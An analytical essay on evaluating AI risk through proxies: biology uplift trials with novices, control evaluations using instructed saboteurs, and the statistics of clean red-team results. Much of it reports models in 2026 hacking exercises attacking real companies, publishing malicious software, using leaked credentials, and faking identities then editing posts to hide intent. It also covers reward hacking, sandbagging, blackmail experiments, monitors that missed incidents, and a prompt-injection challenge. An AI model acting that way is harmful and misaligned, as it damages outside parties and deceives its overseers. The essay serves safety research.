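A written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus, using a harmless virus. Active Site gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to leading AI models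 and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet.

Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to establish much about whether AI helped, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

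The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. Outside forecasters also overestimated success. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasts averaged 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group.

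The AI group made more partial progress, with a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 probably helped a little and are unlikely to have tripled the chance of success.

An earlier pilot was too small to add much evidence. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes eight people who tried basic laboratory work in 2024, some of them with Claude. The pilot found no uplift, but even the people without Claude did surprisingly well.

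### Why computer tasks and laboratory work give different answers

Models of the same generation helped a great deal on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5-fold.

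One reason for the gap is that a novice can get credit on a computer task just by copying the model's answer. Many novices would have done better to copy more. On one molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49%, while novices who used AI scored 25%. In a laboratory, novices also have to act on the answer. Some of the skill they need is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

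But tacit knowledge explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chats in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group. One task, which 12 people in the AI group completed, began with a choice of materials and method that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which suggests a 21% success rate at the bench. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the rate may have been as high as 41%.

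Many of the others had followed bad advice from a model, which a biologist might have noticed but a beginner had no way to spot. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so a new trial could well find more uplift. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to today's models. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

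The biologists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is not much of an obstacle, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial gives this view mixed support. More than half of the internet group grew cells, which experts had expected to be hard for beginners, but only 9 of the 153 participants completed all the core tasks.

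### How volunteers differ from plotters

All these studies assume that how much a model helps a volunteer is a fair guide to how much it would help someone who intended to build a biological weapon. Some differences between the two groups make the estimated uplift too low, and others make it too high.

The most obvious difference between volunteers and real attackers is motive. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were paid by the hour, with no reward for a correct answer, and someone obsessed with an attack would presumably try harder. Greater effort would raise success rates both with and without AI. In the laboratory trial, where almost everyone failed, it would probably also have raised the measured uplift, because the AI group was ahead on the early steps and would have had more chance to turn that lead into finished work.

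Time limits could bias the result either way. OpenAI's sessions lasted five hours, but a plotter might have a year. If a model mainly saves time, a short test exaggerates its value, because the internet group would eventually catch up. There's some evidence against this. Only 2 of OpenAI's 100 participants failed to finish in time, and in Zhang and colleagues' study, more hours barely helped the internet group but usually helped the AI group. In laboratory work, where learning takes months, even eight weeks may be too short for the model's help to show.

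Volunteers can get money and materials more easily than a real plotter could. Active Site supplied the laboratory and everything in it, so its participants never had to find a supplier or explain an order. This makes success look easier than it would be for a plotter. The trial underestimates uplift if a model would help with those missing steps, and overestimates it if nobody could get past them.

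Most of the studies tested people working alone, although OpenAI notes that groups carried out some past attacks. A team that includes a biologist needs less basic explanation, so a study of lone novices may overestimate how much the model helps. But a biologist also asks better questions and notices wrong answers, so the study may instead underestimate it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices do. In OpenAI's study, GPT-4 helped experts more than students, but only the experts had a version that didn't refuse.

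Volunteers also have no reason to fear arrest. A plotter might avoid typing an incriminating question into a service that keeps records, or disguise it so heavily that the answer is useless. Studies that let volunteers ask openly, with approval, therefore overestimate the uplift a monitored chatbot would give a frightened user. A plotter who runs a downloaded model at home has less to fear from using it. However, fear also stops a plotter from asking a professor or posting on a forum, which makes a private adviser more valuable. The Active Site trial imitated this isolation fairly well by barring both groups from contacting anyone for help.

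Volunteers' limited skill at getting answers from a model probably makes the results understate how much help an attacker could get. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, even though all participants received four hours of training. The novices who scored worse than the model alone left much of its ability unused, and a practised user would get more out of it. A plotter with no training might get less than the volunteers did.

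Removing the safeguards has the opposite effect. Anthropic's volunteers used a version of Claude that would not refuse, so their result overestimates how much help a person gets from the public product. It is a fairer estimate for someone with a good jailbreak. Safeguards slowed OpenAI's students somewhat, but 89.6% of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of trouble with them, though several developers have since strengthened their protections.

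Finally, the volunteers are unusually respectable. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check, and 81% of Active Site's participants were undergraduates. It's hard to say which way this biases the results. Reading a page about an invented attacker's grievances may help a student imagine the role, but it won't give the student the attacker's persistence, or the confusion and paranoia that might ruin the project.

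We can't estimate the combined effect of these biases because nobody has measured most of them. My best guess at its direction would be worth little without real cases to check it against.

### Almost nothing to compare with

Real cases are scarce. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five that Anthropic published in September 2026, in which people used Claude for worrying biological research. All five involved scientists, whereas the volunteers in most uplift studies are beginners.

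The best-known historical case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult also tried to make biological weapons. It had money, members with scientific training and years to work, but its biological attacks caused no known deaths. People who study such programmes often conclude that practical skill and organisation are harder to obtain than information, which would make written plans a poor measure of danger. But the cult's scientists may instead have failed because nobody corrected their mistakes, which a good AI adviser could have done. We can't tell which explanation is right from one case that predates chatbots.

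The rarity of attacks could also have more than one explanation. OpenAI found that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had expected, and took the rarity of bioterrorism as a sign that laboratory access and expertise are the real obstacles. That's plausible, but attacks would also be rare if hardly anyone wanted to commit one. Better advice matters much more if many people try and fail than if almost nobody tries.

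Gupta and colleagues are unusual in using history to set their thresholds. They asked experts how likely each plan was to succeed and compared the average with the share of known historical attempts that led to an actual attack. For biology, the experts' averages were 7% for delivering a weapon and 2.6% for causing mass casualties, both below the thresholds.

This is better than choosing a threshold by intuition, but the historical record is probably missing many people who gave up early and unnoticed. Leaving them out makes past attempts look more successful than they were, so the threshold is too high and a model can pass too easily. A small record also gives an imprecise estimate. If it contained ten comparable attempts and all had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, since ten attempts at that rate would all fail about 5% of the time.

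### Is a cautious threshold enough?

Developers know that their volunteers are imperfect stand-ins for real attackers, and they respond mainly by being cautious. Anthropic judged that an uplift of 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5-fold or more would add significant risk. It called written trials much weaker proxies for real situations, but applied a similar threshold to them. Although Opus 4 scored 2.53, below the lower threshold, Anthropic released it with stricter protections because the result was too close to the threshold to rule out danger.

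This is easy to defend as a decision, because unnecessary protections cost money and annoy some biologists, while a missed danger could contribute to a pandemic.

The objection is that nobody can tell how cautious a threshold is without knowing how much uplift would be dangerous in the real world. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had established this. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4 system card that it wasn't sure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far such evaluations are from an estimate of real risk.

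A rough formula shows what is missing. If $N$ people a year attempt an attack, each has a chance $p$ of succeeding without AI, and a model multiplies that chance by $U$, the expected number of successful attacks a year is

$$N \times p \times U.$$

Uplift studies estimate only $U$, and only for volunteers. If $N \times p$ amounts to one attack in 10,000 years, an uplift of 2.53 raises the rate to about one in 4,000 years. If it amounts to one in 100 years, the same uplift raises it to about one in 40 years. A threshold of 2.8 might therefore be very cautious in the first case and reckless in the second. A helpful model might also increase $N$ by encouraging people who otherwise wouldn't have tried, and a study that assigns everyone the task can't detect that.

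No model could have reached the 5-fold line in that trial, because the internet group averaged 25% and even a perfect score with Claude would have been only a 4-fold uplift.

Volunteer trials are better evidence of how models compare than of how far any one model is from a threshold. Under the same rubric, Anthropic measured an uplift of 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Many of the differences between the volunteers and real attackers affect all three figures in similar ways, so they distort the comparison less. A developer can reasonably use uplift estimates in a safety case to argue that a new model helps novices no more than the last one did, but it needs other evidence to argue that either model is safe.

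## Does a model told to misbehave resemble one that misbehaves on its own?

Bioterrorism researchers have at least a few real cases to compare with their volunteers, but no known AI model has settled hostile aims, so researchers who worry about a model deliberately working against its operators have no real case to use. Instead, they test their defences by telling or training a model to act as a saboteur. So far, unprompted misbehaviour has looked rather different. In the most serious cases of 2026, models attacked real organisations while recklessly pursuing a task they had been given, and mostly made no effort to hide it.

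### Why control evaluations need an actor

A control evaluation tests whether oversight would work if a model were trying to cause harm. The overseers may be people, ordinary software, or other AI models that review the first model's actions. Testers need examples of sabotage to find out whether the overseers would detect it. A normal model might never produce any, and the test would then show only that the overseers let honest work through.

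The simplest solution is to instruct a model to misbehave. Testers give it an ordinary job, such as writing a program, together with a secret harmful goal, and measure how often it achieves the goal before the overseers catch it. This measures what the model can do if it tries (its capability), but not how likely it is to try (its propensity). That can be enough for a safety argument, because if a model doing its best to cause harm can't get past the oversight, it matters much less whether the deployed model would try to cause harm.

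But the argument works only if the instructed model is as good at sabotage as a model with its own hostile aims would be, and there are reasons to doubt that. Developers train models to be helpful and honest, so an instructed saboteur may be clumsy or half-hearted. It usually has to act within a single task, while a model with lasting aims could wait months for an opportunity that mattered. Copies of one model following the same instruction will also tend to think of similar plans, and some of those plans may be more blatant than any that a model that cared about the outcome would choose. Each of these weaknesses would make oversight look stronger than it is.

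Other differences can make a simulated saboteur more effective than a real one. Testers can tell it how the oversight works and let it practise, and the instruction gives it one clear goal. If a model picked up bad aims by accident in training, those aims might be muddled, or it might pursue them only occasionally. Without a real hostile model for comparison, nobody can say whether these tests overstate or understate the threat overall.

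A model trained to sabotage doesn't need an instruction in its prompt, so its behaviour is more like a habit than a performance. However, its trainers still choose that behaviour, and they can only train kinds of sabotage they have thought of.

A model told to commit sabotage can also probably tell that it's in a test, since few employers ask for sabotage. Models recognise many less obvious tests too, as Williams and colleagues found when a detector flagged nearly all traditional tests. Events in the summer of 2026 were close to the reverse of the usual fear, which is that a model will behave well when it recognises a test and badly when it doesn't.

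### Four Claude models on the real internet

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw, and had then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude had entered real systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records that the first search had missed. A broader scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

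All four cases happened in hacking exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access and didn't specify which systems were off limits, but a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open. As is normal in these tests, the models ran without the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions.

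| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, then entered an outsider's machine | Nearly always assumed the machine was part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it had permission |
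| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | Explained the signs away |
| Internal research model | Lost its target, then broke into an unrelated company's system | Decided the internet was a replica, but stopped when it recognised a real company |

The Mythos 5 case worries Anthropic most. The model needed an account to publish the package, and it spent hundreds of steps trying to get one, looking for an email address, a phone number and even money. One of the 15 systems, which belonged to a security firm that scans new software, leaked credentials that the model used to enter the firm's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

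The early Opus 4.6 is the most sympathetic of the four. When it realised it had made the task impossible, it tried to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run.

### An honest mistake or a convenient one?

Anthropic's July account described the cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the main fault lay in the test set-up rather than the models' behaviour. It said the models had attacked what they took to be a simulation, as the exercise required. In September, Anthropic partly withdrew this account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

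Several experiments changed Mythos 5's view. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so only about 1% of the time. It could evidently recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently during the task.

The researchers then reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only explicitly telling it that the target was a live machine on the public internet reliably stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

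Reminders also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a message telling it to stay within the named systems was the last thing it read, but 40% of the time when the message came three steps earlier.

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so further proof made no difference, but it touched the real site less often when access was forbidden. It did so in about 69% of unaltered reruns, about 23% of reruns where the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and none where a message from the operator forbade it.

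The internal research model seemed the most responsible in July because it stopped on its own. When Anthropic reran it from just before that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so its good behaviour may have been partly luck. But when the instructions offered an approved way to abandon a broken task, it always did so within four steps of losing its target. It seems more likely that the model persists because its instructions don't say it may stop than because of any intent to attack.

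Anthropic attributed these four cases to recklessness and biased reasoning, and found no attempt to conceal evidence, coordinate with other models or pursue a goal beyond the assigned task. The evidence for recklessness is strong, but it's much harder to say whether Mythos 5 was mistaken or had some internal sign that its excuse was false. Tools that examine the model's internal activity gave a few hints of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic rightly treats as weak evidence. The reruns are imperfect too, because they begin partway through a run that has already gone wrong. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, though it has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

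An instructed saboteur would have been a poor model of these incidents. It has a harmful goal and a reason to hide it, while these models had an authorised goal and a bad justification for how they pursued it. This difference can affect which defences work. When Anthropic later ran its monitors on the records, one designed mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed that model's incident. Fable 5's ordinary hacking classifiers would have blocked it, along with the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents.

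### One testing firm, four developers

Models from three other developers behaved similarly in Irregular's tests. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that one of its models exploited a security flaw in another company's service after a configuration mistake gave the model internet access. OpenAI (2026) describes a model that attacked a real website because the site's address matched the fictional target's name. This incident is separate from the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI's models had to get past the isolation themselves.

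Google disclosed its case last. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), a Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. Google said the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. That is encouraging, but without the transcripts we can't tell how much evidence Gemini needed before it stopped, or whether it would stop again.

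Irregular says the four developers' incidents were all one issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents therefore reveal more about how companies manage suppliers than about AI, whereas four laboratories independently losing control of their models would have revealed a lot about AI. That's a fair reason not to count the cases as four independent discoveries, but the shared fault explains only how the models reached the internet. The models differed in what they did there, and those differences are evidence about the models.

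Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an exercise that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. The firm normally checks that the fictional names it uses don't belong to anyone, but it missed an obscure website. Irregular doesn't think the incident reveals much about any particular model, because the site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. This argument is convincing about the models' skill, but it doesn't address their willingness to attack.

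Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. In most of those runs, the model presumably never encountered a real target, so the low rate is less reassuring than it sounds. To estimate how often a model would attack a real target, we'd need to count only the runs in which it had the chance.

Irregular also points out that a hacking exercise can be unrealistic without internet access, because real attackers use the internet. But allowing access can turn a simulated attack into a real one, as happened to the companies in these cases.

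### Deception that nobody requested

A separate case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to what control evaluations try to imitate. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models in July 2026. This time the testers had deliberately left internet access on so that models could download tools. In 10 runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

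In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The model tried to hide what it had done, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Anthropic's finding of no concealment therefore shouldn't be generalized to Mythos 5 as a whole, because Anthropic's assessment left this case out. Still, the model was trying to complete its assigned exercise, and AISI can't say how far it understood that the people were real. Errors in some of the instructions made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, but the model also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed.

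The counts imply that Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, while Irregular's figure was below 1 in 10,000. A model's rate of misbehaviour evidently depends so much on its task, access and instructions that a single number would mean very little.

### Restaging the incidents

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations of them to test other models. In a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. The lower rates suggest real improvement, but it's hard to know what they imply about the models' behavior outside the simulation.

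In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's written reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. Sometimes it described everything as simulated, and sometimes it accepted that the computers were real but concluded that the people were bots. This was correct, since the test was a simulation. A reckless model could produce the same transcript as a model that would have behaved well towards real people.

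In these exercises, models seem more likely to take harmful actions when they recognise a test, so the results could overstate how often they would misbehave outside one. If models always behaved better in tests they recognised, testers could treat the results as a lower limit on misbehaviour. Anthropic suspects that training contributes, because many training tasks are simulations and a model may learn to assume it's in one whenever it is unsure. A model that wrongly assumes this could do real harm if it has internet access.

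The restaging also revealed a gap in Anthropic's earlier tests, which had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules. A broken task and a long enough run were sufficient to expose this weakness without a saboteur.

### The dispute over staged misbehaviour

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) argue that much of the evidence for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that people don't want, is too weak to support strong claims either way. They compare it to research in the 1960s and 1970s that seemed to show apes learning language. That work collapsed after Herb Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

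Summerfield and colleagues see a similar risk when researchers write the scenario, supply the motive and then report what the model does. In one study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. A less alarming explanation is that the models were following instructions. In a blackmail experiment, the scenario put the model under heavy pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal. The experiment shows that a model can blackmail someone, but not how often one would in a less contrived situation.

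They also suggest a control. Suppose a model is told to finish some maths problems but also to shut itself down, and it sometimes ignores the shutdown instruction. Researchers could give it the same kind of conflict in a harmless story, such as being told to recommend one dessert and then learning that another is better. If it wavers just as often, the original result is evidence about how it handles conflicting instructions, not about a wish to survive.

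The critique also applies to test recognition. A model that can sort transcripts into tests and real conversations doesn't necessarily apply that ability to its own situation. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to an image classifier that can distinguish indoor scenes from outdoor ones but can't identify where its own computer is. In the 2026 transcripts, the models repeatedly discussed whether their own surroundings were real, which addresses part of this objection. But they reached the wrong conclusion, which is a good reason not to treat such reasoning as knowledge.

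Researchers who stage these scenarios can reply that they weren't trying to measure how common the behaviour is. One team that showed a model lying about insider trading called its result an existence proof. Such a proof is useful when the behaviour could be catastrophic, because waiting for natural examples could mean waiting until the harm is done. This reply seems right, provided that people who cite the result claim only that a model can behave this way.

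Much of the critique does not apply to control evaluations, because they need a model that misbehaves when instructed to. It does apply when someone presents an instructed saboteur as evidence of models' own goals. Control evaluations face a different objection, that a model following instructions may not be a good enough saboteur.

The incidents of 2026 give some support to both sides. Models deceived and attacked real people without anyone telling them to, which is harder to dismiss than blackmail in a scripted test. But the models had already been told to hack something. Several of the incidents also involved an impossible task and unclear rules, much like the contrived scenarios, although nobody had set these conditions up deliberately.

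### Misbehaviour that grows out of cheating

Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by cheating, lets researchers study misbehaviour without scripting it or waiting for it to arise by accident. In work published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained, such as trying to sabotage safety research. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

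This is still partly staged, because the researchers chose tasks that a model could cheat on. But they didn't script the sabotage, so it is better evidence of how bad aims might arise than sabotage by a model obeying an order. Anthropic has since used a similar model when it restaged the Hugging Face break-in. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking, and this version attacked in 38% of runs. In a control evaluation, a model like this seems a valuable addition to a saboteur that follows instructions, because it may use methods the testers wouldn't have chosen.

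A small choice of words can also lead AI agents to cheat. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7% did so anyway. In teams that could see a record of each other's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. This difference does not by itself show that being in a team makes agents more likely to cheat.

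A further experiment pointed to a simpler cause, a difference in instructions. Teams, but not single agents, had been told that passing the visible tests was enough for their code to count as accepted. When single agents were told the same thing, 30 of 68 cheated. Summerfield and colleagues had asked for this kind of control.

A control evaluation with a single instructed saboteur would also miss misbehaviour that passes from one agent to another. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up.

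## What does it prove when no simulated attack succeeds?

Every kind of simulated attacker, from a list of old jailbreaks to a model told to commit sabotage, sometimes fails completely. This is good evidence of safety only if the attacker would probably have succeeded against a weak system, so a skilled attacker's failure can be strong evidence. But it does little to rule out very rare system failures, or flaws in places where nobody looked, and running the same test again may add almost nothing.

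### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur calculates the strength of this evidence by comparing two possibilities, that the system is weak and that it is strong. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one trial succeeds against a weak system, and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against a strong one. If $n$ independent trials all fail, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

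The new odds that the system is weak are the old odds times this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

Suppose a developer runs 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, on a model that could be weak or strong. A weak model would give a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000, and a strong one to 1 in 2,000. The weak model would pass the whole test 59% of the time, which is 0.77 times as often as the strong one. A pass is therefore almost no evidence that the model is strong, and somebody who thought there was a 50% chance that it was weak should now think it's about 44%.

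The same 520 prompts give much stronger evidence when failures are common. If a weak model fails on 1 in 100 prompts and a strong one on 1 in 200, the ratio is 0.07, and the 50% probability that the model is weak falls to 7%. But the rarer the failure, the more prompts a developer needs. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a practical maximum. If a strong model fails half as often as a weak one, even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't halve the odds that the model is weak once the weak model's failure rate is below about 1 in 70,000. Nobody knows whether failures involving the worst kinds of misuse are that rare, but they could be.

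The required ratio depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts at even odds that the model is unsafe and judges releasing an unsafe model to be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator should want a ratio of 0.01 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts if a weak model fails 1 time in 100, and 92,097 if it fails 1 time in 10,000.

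A single failure can also be weak evidence about the failure rate. If a weak model fails 1 time in 1,000 and a safer one 1 time in 2,000, one harmful answer among the 520 multiplies the odds that the model is weak by only 1.54. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, one harmful answer is evidence that the model is the safer one, because a weak model would usually have given about five. A failure that testers can reproduce does prove that the model can give the harmful answer, while a test with no failures can't rule this out.

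Each trial by a skilled attacker provides far more evidence. Suppose a red team would break 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If one campaign fails, the likelihood ratio of weak to strong is 0.11, which lowers the probability that the system is weak from 50% to 10%. A prompt set that catches a weak model once in 1,000 prompts would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a success to provide equally strong evidence.

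The whole campaign counts as one trial here, however many messages the red team sends. If a tester bases each of 100 messages on the reply to the last, the messages aren't independent, and counting them as 100 trials would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. Fixed prompt sets have a milder version of this problem, since their writers often produce many prompts from one template. If each template produced 25 prompts whose results were slightly correlated (0.1, where 1 means identical), 520 prompts would count as only about 150 independent ones.

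A high attack success rate against weak systems isn't enough to make a failed campaign strong evidence of safety either. A team that breaks 90% of weak systems and 85% of strong ones fails against 10% and 15% of them, respectively. One campaign without a successful attack therefore has a ratio of 0.67, which is only weak evidence that the system is strong.

To use any of this, a developer has to know $q_1$ and $q_0$. Kaur suggests measuring $q_1$ with a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers elicit the harm from them. Measuring $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. If the model under test recognises the test and behaves better, the control will overstate how effective the red team was.

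### Two thousand people and no leaked secret

Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant and trick it into revealing a secret. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had a list of things it must never do in response to an email.

When $n$ independent trials all fail, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below

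$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 6,000 attempts, this gives an upper limit of about 1 in 2,000. But one person's attempts probably resemble each other, so it's safer to count people instead of attempts, which raises the limit to about 1 in 670.

This result compares well with the public contest that OpenAI later used to test GPT-Red, where 0.5% of attempts on the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. At that rate, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 leaks. Irarrázaval's assistant may have been harder to fool, or his attackers may have been worse. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the contestants had prize money to win and knew more about their target.

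The setting was also unusual, with so many emails arriving that Google suspended the assistant's account. If the assistant could see many of them together, it may have been more suspicious than one that receives a single malicious email among a hundred ordinary ones. The limit of 1 in 670 applies to people like these in a setting like this, so it may not hold for criminals who target a working assistant.

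### Flaws where nobody looked

Kaur's formula needs an accurate value of $q_1$, which is easy to overestimate. A red team might break 90% of the weak systems it practises on because those systems have the kinds of flaw it looks for. If the real system has a different kind of flaw, the team has what Gaikwad calls a coverage gap.

A simple illustration, which isn't Kaur's and uses invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Let $f$ be the chance that a weak system's flaw lies where the simulated attacker looks. If it lies elsewhere, the attacker does no better than against a strong system. The likelihood ratio after $n$ clean trials is then

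$$f\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n + (1-f).$$

More trials shrink the first part towards zero but do not change $1-f$. The table shows the probability that the system is weak, starting from 50%, with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$.

| Clean trials | Attacker looks everywhere ($f=1$) | $f=0.9$ | $f=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 17% | 36% |
| Two | 1.2% | 10% | 34% |
| Endless repetition | 0% | 9% | 33% |

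With $f = 0.5$, the first clean trial accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the estimated chance that the system is weak. After another ten years of clean trials by the same team, that chance would still be one in three.

A second campaign helps much more if a different team runs it. Suppose the second team also has a 50% chance of looking in the right place and chooses where to look independently of the first. If each team runs one campaign and finds nothing, the probability of a weakness falls to 24%, compared with 34% after two such campaigns by the same team. If the second team looks only where the first didn't, and together they cover everything, the probability falls to 10%. But if both teams use the same tool, the second may add very little.

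Nobody knows $f$ for a real red team. A developer could estimate it from past releases by checking what share of the flaws found after launch lay in places its testers had searched. This estimate would probably be too high, because it leaves out flaws that nobody has found or reported. Capture-recapture also misses flaws that no team looks for. Even a rough estimate would be useful, though, because a developer that thinks $f$ is 0.5 should spend its next million dollars on a different kind of attacker.

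### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

A test in which no simulated attack succeeds is only one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could build a safety case about the risk of misuse. Their method uses the time a red team spends evading safeguards to estimate expected harm, and nearly every step depends on how faithfully the simulated attackers represent real ones.

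| What the developer does | What it assumes about real attackers |
|---|---|
| Experts write a set of harmful requests | Novices would ask for similar things |
| A red team tries to get answers, and the developer records the time | Red teamers are, on average, at least as capable, motivated and well equipped as novices |
| A second team measures the delay that bans cause | Experts can allow for illegal methods that testers can't use |
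| The developer combines the results and extends the trend | The work stays about as hard beyond the point where testers stopped |
| A mathematical model converts the delay into risk | Novices would make the same requests in the same order, and would give up if the work took too long |
| The developer forecasts risk a month ahead | No new method will spread faster than the developer can respond |

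The conversion from delay to risk works as follows. Suppose a novice makes $r$ requests at a rate of $Q$ a day, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes an extra $E(r)$ days. If $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ is the chance of success after $t$ days with an unguarded model, and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ is the chance with a guarded one, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

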